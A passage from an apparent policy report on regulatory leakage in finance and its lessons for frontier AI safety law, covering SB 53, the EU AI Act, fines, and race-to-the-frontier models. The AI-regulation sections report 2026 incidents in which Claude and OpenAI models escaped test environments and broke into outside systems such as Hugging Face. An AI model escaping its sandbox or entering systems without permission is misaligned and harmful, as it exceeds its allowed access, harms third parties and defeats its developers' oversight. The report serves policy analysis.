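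Weak enforcement seems to attract offenders, although pay matters more. Brokers with serious misconduct were less likely to move into insurance in states whose insurance regulator had a bigger budget or imposed larger fines per agent. Where the budget was about 77% above average, they were roughly 0.9 percentage points less likely to move. The typical broker earns about $13,000 a year more than the typical insurance agent, and where this gap was much larger than usual, they were 2.8 points less likely to move. Higher pay can therefore keep people in a strictly regulated industry, including some its regulator might prefer to see leave.

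### Firms that changed regulator without choosing to

The people in these studies mostly chose to move or were forced out by their employers, so the studies cannot easily distinguish weak supervision attracting careless advisers (selection) from weak supervision making ordinary advisers careless (adaptation).

In the United States, the Dodd–Frank Act moved investment advisory firms that managed between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators, starting in January 2012. The firms' legal duties stayed the same, and Congress made the change mainly to free the SEC to supervise hedge funds and similar businesses. *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compared 2,089 firms that moved with 4,683 that stayed under the SEC and managed less than $1 billion.

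On average, 1.07% of the advisers in these firms received a customer complaint each year. After the change, the rate at the firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the firms that stayed. Complaints were falling overall, from 1.69% of advisers in 2009 to 0.68% in 2014, so the firms that moved may have improved less rather than got worse. The firms that moved had about 5,800 advisers a year, so the effect amounts to only roughly 20 more advisers with complaints each year.

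More complaints do not necessarily mean worse advice. Reuter (2018), in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, pointed out that a change of regulator can affect both the chance of detecting real misconduct and the number of false alarms. For example, a local regulator might be better at helping clients notice that something is wrong.

Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most where state regulators had fewer resources and where the firm was far from the regulator's office. If the rise had come from good regulators uncovering more misconduct, it should have been largest in states with well-funded regulators. Most of the rise came from firms with less sophisticated clients, whereas sophisticated clients should have complained more if clients were watching their advisers more closely to make up for weaker supervision. The rise also lasted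 until at least 2014, so a burst of publicity in 2012 probably doesn't explain it.

Worse conduct is the most likely explanation, but the study acknowledges another. Once the SEC had fewer firms to supervise, it may have supervised them better, which would widen the gap even if the firms that moved behaved as before.

This is good evidence of adaptation, because the firms did not choose their new regulator. Within the same firm, complaints rose more for advisers who already had complaints against them, so weaker supervision seems to have mattered most for advisers who were already inclined to cut corners. Complaints also rose more at firms with greater conflicts of interest and at firms with less competition.

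### When lending moves to other companies

Leakage can also happen when no firm or person moves. If a rule makes an activity expensive for one kind of company, another kind can take over the business.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators tightened the rules for banks, including by making them fund more of their lending with shareholders' money. The rules did not apply in the same way to shadow banks, which lend but do not take deposits. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that shadow banks' share of new home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015.

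Some of this growth came from better technology, since several of the fastest-growing lenders operated mainly online. To separate the effects of technology and regulation, Buchak and colleagues compared places where regulation of local banks increased by different amounts. Banks cut back more where the burden rose more, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. The researchers then used a model of the mortgage market to estimate that regulation accounted for about 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for about 30%.

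The 60% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the comparison between places also suggests that regulation mattered. This large-scale displacement happened without any lender breaking the law. The new loans were not necessarily worse. One purpose of bank regulation is to protect depositors' savings, which are not at risk when a lender without depositors fails.

### How much protection is left

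Leakage reduces the benefit of a strict rule but doesn't necessarily cancel it. At the rates in the earlier table, 100 brokers with serious misconduct on their records would commit about 2 new offences a year if they stayed brokers. If FINRA pushes them out and all 100 become insurance agents, they would commit 2.64 a year. If only half do and the others leave finance, the total would be 1.32.

On these figures, pushing brokers out reduces misconduct as long as no more than about 76% of them continue in insurance. If the true rate among insurance agents were 4%, because many offences go unrecorded, the limit would be 50%. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the 98% figure includes everyone who left. The calculation also treats all offences as equally harmful and assumes that weaker supervision causes the higher rate. If those brokers would have offended just as often under FINRA,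 pushing them out reduces misconduct whenever any of them leave finance.

Brokerage customers are safer once the worst brokers have gone, even if the total number of offences does not fall. This benefit depends on advisers harming mainly their own clients. It would be much smaller if an AI developer moved beyond a regulator's reach and built a model that could harm people anywhere.

A strict regime can also attract careful people. According to the 2025 study, only 3% of brokers who gave up their FINRA registration and became SEC-registered investment advisers had misconduct records, compared with 7% of current brokers and 14% of former brokers who went into insurance. SEC advisers have a stronger legal duty to their clients than brokers do, although the SEC inspects them less often. Clients who want that protection can choose an adviser who must provide it, so careful advisers have a reason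 to accept the stricter duty.

But most clients don't know these differences exist. An investor who looks up an insurance agent in a state database will often find no disciplinary history, even if FINRA has barred the agent. The investor would have no reason to search FINRA's BrokerCheck as well. Honigsberg and colleagues therefore propose a single public database for everyone who gives financial advice. They also want regulators to review the licence of anyone who leaves another regime after misconduct. Most regulators check people hardest when they first apply, which does little to stop an adviser who got the second licence years before the offence.

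## Which AI developers current safety rules reach

Frontier AI developers, like financial advisers, answer to several regulators with different powers. Three American states and the European Union have safety laws for the most advanced models. The oldest of the state laws took effect only in January 2026, so we know much less about its effects than about those of tax or financial rules. But we can tell which developers these laws cover, how a regulator would learn of a breach and whether the fines are large enough to matter.

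### Three state laws and the EU's AI Act

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to a summary by the policy group Center Forward (2026). The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each developer decides how much to promise in its framework.

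*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence so the government can check it. The evidence is also meant to help legislators write better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

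The drawback of this flexibility is that California neither sets a minimum safety standard that frontier models must meet before release nor requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). A new state law lets the government accredit auditors, but developers need not use them.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted a law based on the other two in mid-2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

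The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", a category that normally includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher and add a revenue test.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
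|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Much the same | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Main duties | Publish a framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Much the same | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |
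| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Regulator can fine from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

These differences in scope determine which developers are exempt. A developer too small for SB 53's main duties can still be subject to all of the duties under Europe's rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that such details have often been significant obstacles to legislation.

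The state laws may not last. KPMG warns that some could be overturned by a challenge under a presidential order against state AI rules, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's.

### How regulators learn of a breach

Several incidents in 2026 tested the duty to report. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In the best-known case, which OpenAI confirmed in July, two of its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

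California officials said this break-in fell below SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law defines catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. A developer must also report losing control of a model if someone dies or gets hurt, but a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047.

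Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. 高 (2026) reports the remark in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* gives two more examples. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told EU officials about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence, because the duty to report depends on how one reads a single definition. If the narrow reading is right, the law does not cover these incidents, so OpenAI broke no rule and a larger fine would make no difference.

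Regulators have other sources of information. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, can demand documents, require access to a model and test it. It has also opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build on someone else's model and for whistleblowers. California relies more heavily on developers' own disclosures. Late amendments also restricted who qualifies for its whistleblower protections, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The main protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an ordinary engineer who notices that a colleague has skipped a test may have less protection.

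### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it asked additional questions of companies whose models carry systemic risk. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

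By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted doubt about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act's duties mostly apply to models already on the European market. If they don't extend to unreleased models, a developer could obey every rule on its public products while running a more dangerous model in-house. SB 53 does address such models by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using them internally.

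California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 15 November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

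Older and broader laws can fill some of the gaps in a new one. The break-in was too small to trigger SB 53's reporting duty, but OpenAI, a leading developer, is still in court over it. However, the break-in came to light because OpenAI disclosed it. If developers are sued over incidents they disclose but go unpunished when they say nothing about similar ones, partial enforcement would be particularly harmful, because the developers that disclose most may suffer most.

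### What the White House Accord adds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI.

Mascellino describes four layers of control in the accord. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack other systems, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the whole arrangement. The outside audit goes further than California's SB 53, which does not require one.

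The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that its text refers only vaguely to future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

Gan used the racing model from earlier to estimate what such audits could achieve. In that model, each developer initially devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety and the rest to serving customers. If audits push every developer to raise the safety share to 25%, the developers also race harder, raising the capability share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a limit on capability research that applies to every developer, the chance would be about 4%.

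The exact figures deserve little weight because the model ignores what developers earn from customers along the way. It lets a developer spend 25% on safety and 75% on capability, which leaves nothing for its customers, and no real company could afford that for long. The more general point is plausible, though. Audits can make each step of development safer without giving anyone a reason to slow down, so a careful developer that does slow down still loses ground.

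### Which developers fall into which gap

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lets AI developers choose their own level of commitment. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but have to show that they comply in another way.

| Developers | EU code, August 2025 | Main gap in enforcement |
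|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI | Signed in full | Regulators may not notice a breach, and state fines are small |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | The same |
| Meta | Refused | The same, with less agreement on what counts as compliance |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | Had not signed | Western regulators cannot easily inspect them or collect a fine |
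| Developers with revenue below $500 million | Varies | California and New York exempt them from the main duties |

Whether a company signed the code is weak evidence of how careful it is. Mistral AI signed in full, yet METR listed it among the companies that had not published a safety framework by December 2025. The code allows this because a company can share its framework with the AI Office without publishing all of it. Meta refused to sign the code but later signed the White House Accord. The EU uses the code to help decide whether a company has broken the law, whereas the accord has no penalties, so Meta may have preferred the commitment with lighter consequences for breaking it. Meta may also have sincerely objected to the code, which it said created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

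Current safety rules can legally apply to Chinese developers. The AI Act covers foreign companies that sell in Europe, and Alibaba's revenue is far above California's threshold, though younger companies such as Moonshot may fall below it. But the rules are hard to enforce in China. Officials from Brussels or Sacramento cannot inspect a laboratory in Beijing at will, and a company with no assets in Europe can ignore a fine if it is willing to give up European sales.

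Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The EU can order a company to stop offering such a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also remove many of the model's safeguards. China has its own AI rules, but these concentrate on the output of AI services offered to the public and on the labeling of AI-made content.

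In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that ordinary regulation is feasible for domestic uses of AI but works poorly on development at the global frontier. For example, a regulator can reach a European hospital that uses a Chinese model even if it cannot reach the company that trained the model.

### When a fine is large enough

In the earlier model, a firm with no scruples breaks a rule when doing so saves more than the fine times the chance of getting caught. A fine of F therefore deters a breach that saves k only if the chance of getting caught is above k/F.

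OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put the company's annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company making $20 billion a year, which is probably a low figure for a leading developer. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

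This table gives the chance of detection needed to deter three breaches. The savings are invented, but they might correspond to not writing a report, skipping a round of outside tests and releasing a model several weeks early.

| Saving from the breach | California ($1 million) | New York, repeat violation ($3 million) | EU ($600 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 20% | 7% | 0.03% |
| $5 million | Not even at 100% | Not even at 100% | 0.8% |
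| $50 million | Not even at 100% | Not even at 100% | 8% |

California's fine can therefore enforce cheap duties, especially those that outsiders can check. Anyone can see that a developer has released a model without the required report, so the chance of detection is close to 100% and a $1 million fine is more than enough. The fine is far too small to make a developer run an expensive test if nobody would notice that it was skipped. If a court counted ten missing tests as ten violations, the total fine of $10 million would deter a developer from skipping them to save $5 million if the chance of detection were 50%, which is still high for tests run inside a company.

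The table uses Europe's maximum fine, which looks much more effective. If the AI Office typically imposed a tenth of that, the $50 million breach would be profitable unless the chance of detection was above 83%. The office has yet to show how it will use its powers.

It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This is a stronger tool than fines. A developer that earned a fifth of its $20 billion revenue in Europe would lose $4 billion if it were excluded for a full year. Even a 2% chance of that loss would outweigh a saving of $50 million. The threat is weaker for a developer with few European customers, which is another reason the Act affects American leaders more than their Chinese rivals.

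American developers may still comply with the state laws. Most of the leading ones had already published safety frameworks before SB 53, so complying adds only modest costs, and in the earlier model firms often obey inexpensive rules even when enforcement is weak. The fines start to matter when a framework requires something expensive, such as holding back a finished AI model. A developer can also legally avoid that expense by weakening its framework beforehand.

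### How close the less regulated developers are

A safety rule can displace a leading developer only if a less regulated rival has a product good enough to take the leader's customers. Some rivals seem to have one. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding the large American developers' commercial advantage.

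It is harder to say how many months behind these models are. A model can match a rival's benchmark scores without being as reliable in everyday work, and it may be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. A comparison of public models also leaves out any models the leading developers are running only internally.

Gan's figures give a rough idea of how much a lead of a few months helps. If each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.08, a three-month lead makes a two-way contest about 56 to 44 in the leader's favour. A 30-day hold that delayed the leader's whole programme would reduce that to about 54 to 46, and three such holds would erase the lead. With a lead of six or seven months, the contest would start at about 62 to 38, and the leader could go through several such delays and still be ahead.

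Rivals can narrow a developer's lead through distillation, which means sending its stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than working out how to build the stronger model from scratch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of distilling their models. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but both companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

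Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The American companies have an interest in attributing it to copying, because the other explanation is that their rivals are good at building models.

When rivals copy a leading developer's model, the leader loses a larger share of the earnings from its lead by obeying a safety rule. Suppose it earns an extra $100 million for every month it is ahead of its closest rival. With a nine-month lead it earns an extra $900 million, and a rule that delays it by a month takes a ninth of that. If copying shortens the lead to three months, it earns an extra $300 million, and the same rule takes a third. The copier can also leave out the leader's safeguards by training on the model's useful answers and not its refusals.

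Discussions of the "China gap" often miss that a safety rule that delays the leading developer may also delay companies that learn from its model. These companies cannot start until they have access to the model, so if the rule delays its release by a month, their copy may also arrive about a month later, leaving the lead roughly the same. A rival that relies on copying therefore gains much less from the delay than one that does its own research. This protection disappears if another leading developer ignores the rule and releases on time, because the copier can learn from that developer's model instead.

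### Has a safety rule driven any developer away?

No frontier developer has clearly closed, moved or lost market share because of an AI safety rule, despite many predictions that this would happen.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within days he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later signed the Act's code of practice. In 2024 eight members of Congress from California opposed a state bill, SB 1047, and warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from Californians. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody can test that prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic were still based in San Francisco almost a year after a narrower state law, SB 53, took effect.

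Rules can affect where a company releases a product. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release a new image-and-text model in Europe, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about using Europeans' personal data for training, so it is not evidence that safety rules have the same effect. Companies also seem willing to comply to some extent to stay in a large market. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, then made changes and restored the service.

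Moving within the United States would achieve little. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest standard that the states have in common. A company that has already written a framework for California gains almost nothing by moving to Texas if it still wants customers in California and New York.

The companies' finances show no sign of displacement either. According to Basu, a leaked prospectus in September 2026 laid out Anthropic's path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly raising money at about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53, and Basu calls its CEO, Dario Amodei, the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down. That reputation for caution has not prevented Anthropic from growing very fast.

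But this is weak evidence that stricter rules would be harmless. SB 53 mostly requires documents, New York's law is not yet in force, and the EU has been able to impose fines only since August. Demand for AI is also growing so quickly that a developer could lose a few points of market share because of a rule and still report record revenue. Researchers cannot study a handful of frontier developers the way Di Marzio and colleagues studied every firm in Italy. The evidence on tax suggests that cheats displace compliant firms when cheating saves a lot and both sell nearly the same thing. AI developers save fairly little by breaking current rules, but their products are becoming more alike.

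### The complaint that safety rules protect large developers

Some critics fear the opposite, that safety rules will strengthen the leading developers. In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or part of it, turns regulation to its own advantage. Stokel-Walker notes that the large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models threaten their business.

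The complaint has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes a smaller share of a large company's revenue. If tests and reports cost $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. A rule that covered every developer equally could therefore push out small ones, however careful they were. The EU's maximum fine also weighs more on small companies. For a company with €50 million in annual revenue, it is €15 million, or 30% of that revenue, although the AI Office must keep fines proportionate.

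The idea that large companies use safety rules to hold back smaller rivals fits SB 53 poorly, because start-ups fall below the revenue threshold and only their large competitors bear the compliance costs. The bill's history doesn't suggest that incumbents designed it as a barrier, either. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them. Companies that wanted to burden their smaller rivals would have asked for a stricter law that applied to everyone. The industry is divided, though, and Anthropic might gain from a law that OpenAI or Meta would rather not have.

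People also move between the companies and the organisations that advise on regulating them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. There are few experts to choose from, and such moves make it hard for legislators to find advisers with no connection to the companies. The moves do not show that either man's advice was biased.

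A company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence of whether the rule works. A careful developer that expects to lose business to rivals who skip safety tests has a commercial reason to want the tests made compulsory, and so does a developer that merely wants fewer competitors. One way to tell them apart is by what they ask for. The careful developer would want regulators to check the companies most able to compete with it, including the large ones, while the other would be content with paperwork that it can afford and a newcomer can't.

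## Should a careful AI developer stop if its rivals will not?

A careful developer cannot make its rivals take the tests it wants for everyone, so it can only decide how long to follow strict rules that they do not. Anthropic and OpenAI have both addressed this question in their safety frameworks.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky describes "if-then commitments", which are promises that if a model crosses a capability threshold, its developer will delay release or further development until the required protections are in place. Karnofsky feared that careful developers would keep such promises while others rushed ahead, and thought that most ways of reducing AI risk had the same problem. The problem did not look urgent in 2024, because a few developers interested in such commitments seemed likely to build the next generation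 of leading models. But Karnofsky expected any given ability to become cheaper to reproduce, which would bring in more developers and make it less likely that all of them followed the same rules.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, dropped that promise. The company called the difficulty a collective action problem, meaning that developers could reduce the risk only by acting together. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

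Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons in its announcement of the change. First, its tests had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, the old policy implied protections for future models that one company might not be able to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A developer that had promised to wait for such security might have had to pause for years.

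The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic promises to keep thorough records of its own AI development, search them for problems and let an outside expert review its report on the risks. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers would have to show that even users backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with the model or a stolen copy of it.

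Anthropic can now justify going ahead with a dangerous model partly on the grounds that rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If it does, it must publish how its protections compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the company's board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the decision.

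OpenAI had added a narrower exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's.

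OpenAI's exception applies once a rival releases its product, which outsiders can see. Karnofsky's escape clause would apply earlier, before the rival had built its model. Anthropic went further than either by removing the promise before any rival had forced it to. Karnofsky has worked at Anthropic since 2025, and the company earns more by continuing than by pausing, so it has a financial interest in the argument. That interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, not proof that it is wrong.

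### What the argument needs

The case for carrying on rests on four claims:

- The rivals will keep going if the careful developer stops.
- The rivals are less careful.
- A careful developer at the frontier lowers the overall risk by more than its own progress raises it.
- The developer can loosen its rules and stay just as careful.

An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. Developers A and B are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful model. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if A builds it first and 20% if B does. Competition makes both hurry, which adds 3 percentage points to the risk. If A carries on, the risk is the average of 10% and 20%, plus 3 points, or 18%. If A stops, B builds the model without competition and the risk is 20%, so A should carry on, though the difference is only 2 points.

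| Change to the example | Risk if A carries on | Risk if A stops | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 20% | Carry on |
| B slows down too if A stops, which cuts B's risk to 17% | 18% | 17% | Stop |
| B is as careful as A | 13% | 10% | Stop |
| Competition adds 6 points instead of 3 | 21% | 20% | Stop |
| Looser rules raise A's own risk to 16% | 21% | 20% | Stop |

If any one of the claims fails, A should stop. The case for carrying on is less fragile when B is reckless. If B's risk were 40%, the overall risk would be 28% if A carried on and 40% if it stopped, and A should carry on even if competition added 6 points or its own risk rose to 16%. The case is therefore strongest against a reckless rival and weakest among developers with similar standards, which may include the leading American ones.

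### Could one developer's pause lead to another's?

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine whether rivals would in fact keep going. In their model, two companies each choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge determines the safe level of capability and advances steadily, but more slowly than a company at full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the leading model is at or below the safe level. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits could happen at any time, and the risk increases the further the leading model is above that level.

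The companies care only about profit, which grows with their own capability and shrinks with their rival's. In one of the paper's examples, a company's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of full speed. The units don't matter here. Suppose the two companies are level and exactly at the safe level:

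- If both race, their profits grow at a rate of 2 − 1 = 1.
- If both slow to the pace of safety, their profits grow at half that rate, 0.5, without any danger.
- Racing together therefore gains 0.5 in growth, which is worthwhile only if the rate of disaster is below 0.5.

A leader whose rival always races loses more by slowing down. Its progress halves, which reduces its growth by 1, while the rival's progress continues. It would still slow down for a while if the rate of disaster were above 1.

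When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is very high, they can't both race forever, because the leader would do better to slow down. In between, where the rate of disaster is from 0.5 to 1, the companies can settle into either racing or restraint, and both would earn more from restraint. They may keep racing only because each expects the other to. At a rate of 0.9, a company with a small lead loses about 1.5% of its expected profits if it slows down and its rival never does. If the rival would slow down in response, the same slowdown leads to lasting safety.

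A leader whose capability is already above the safe level might race a little further, to a margin it chooses, and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. The extra capability keeps earning money during the pause. But if safety is too far behind, the leader loses more by waiting than it gains, so it never stops. A developer that plans to pause once the danger is undeniable may therefore leave it too late.

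Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers often use models internally before releasing them, so a company could race for months before its rival noticed. In the same example, with a constant disaster rate of 0.9, lasting restraint is worth 0.40 to each company. Racing is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once and joins in, and 0.417 if the rival never notices, so restraint lasts only if the rival would find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that restraint breaks down once a hidden head start would raise a company's profits by more than about 36% over what it would earn if both companies started racing at the same time.

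In the model, both companies know how great the danger is, but Anthropic could not establish how dangerous even its own models' biological abilities were. A rival that believes the danger is low would keep racing no matter how open everyone else was.

### Waiting for the other to stop first

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this kind of rival. In the model, a company that stops developing cannot start again, and only further development is dangerous, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped. The companies can then keep earning money from what they have already built.

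If each company sees immediately when the other stops, they do not race for long. They eventually reach a point where the added danger outweighs the gain from further progress. Either company can then end the race by stopping, knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop too.

This changes if news travels slowly. Suppose, reading the paper's unit of time as a year, that disaster strikes on average after one year of racing. A company's own progress raises its profits by 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and the company discounts future income by 10% a year. It takes two years on average to find out that a rival has stopped. The paper's formulas then give these values:

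| What happens | Value to the company, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop at once | 10 |
| The rival stops first, and the company stops when it finds out | 5.5 |
| The company stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| The company stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

Each company would rather stop second than first, so each may wait for the other while the danger continues, which economists call a war of attrition. Stopping first is still better for a company than racing until disaster. With these numbers, an endless race is sustainable only if news that one company has stopped takes more than 15 years on average to reach the other.

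Now suppose the rival might be reckless and never stop. Stopping first gains the company about 2.1 years of profit if the rival is sensible and costs it about 0.4 years of profit if the rival is reckless. The company can therefore expect to gain by stopping first if there is at least a 17% chance that the rival is sensible.

That low bar depends on an extreme level of danger. If the rate of disaster were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the chance would have to be 38%. Below 0.5 a year, a company would carry on even after its rival had stopped, because further progress would be worth the risk to it. A developer that sincerely thinks the danger is small would therefore behave like a reckless one.

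Two companies that stop on the same date need even less trust. With the original numbers, stopping together can hold if each company thinks there is at least a 9% chance that the other is sensible. Faster news can undermine this, because a company then loses less by waiting to check that its rival has stopped. If each company puts that chance at about 8%, stopping together can work when news takes three years but not when it takes one. A company would gain by stopping first only if news arrived within about seven months.

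Fudenberg and Koh note that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and they concern a pause that everyone joins. Still, they suggest that these two companies might respond if a rival stopped, though not that every company close behind them would.

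### How much a rival gains from racing

A rival's response also depends on what it would give up by slowing down. Gan estimates this for three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the work of machine learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The question is how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. In the main scenario, the delay must lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Three motives make up this figure:

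- The company prefers to earn money sooner, which accounts for 0.0025.
- It counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, because the danger also falls on the other two companies. This adds 0.005.
- A delay reduces its chance of becoming the commercial leader, which adds 0.075.

A rule that bound all three companies would leave only the first motive, since nobody would fall behind. They would extend the takeoff period from 18 months to 69, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If the companies acted separately but speed did not affect who became the leader, the period would last 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. The contest for leadership would then account for about 91% of the difference in the chance of catastrophe between racing and a common rule.

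But the motives reinforce each other, so their shares depend on which one Gan removes first. If Gan first makes each company count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, and the contest explains only about 39% of the difference. The average of the two answers is 65%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at an assumed speed. So the 0.075 is whatever the other motives could not explain, and nobody has measured it in the industry.

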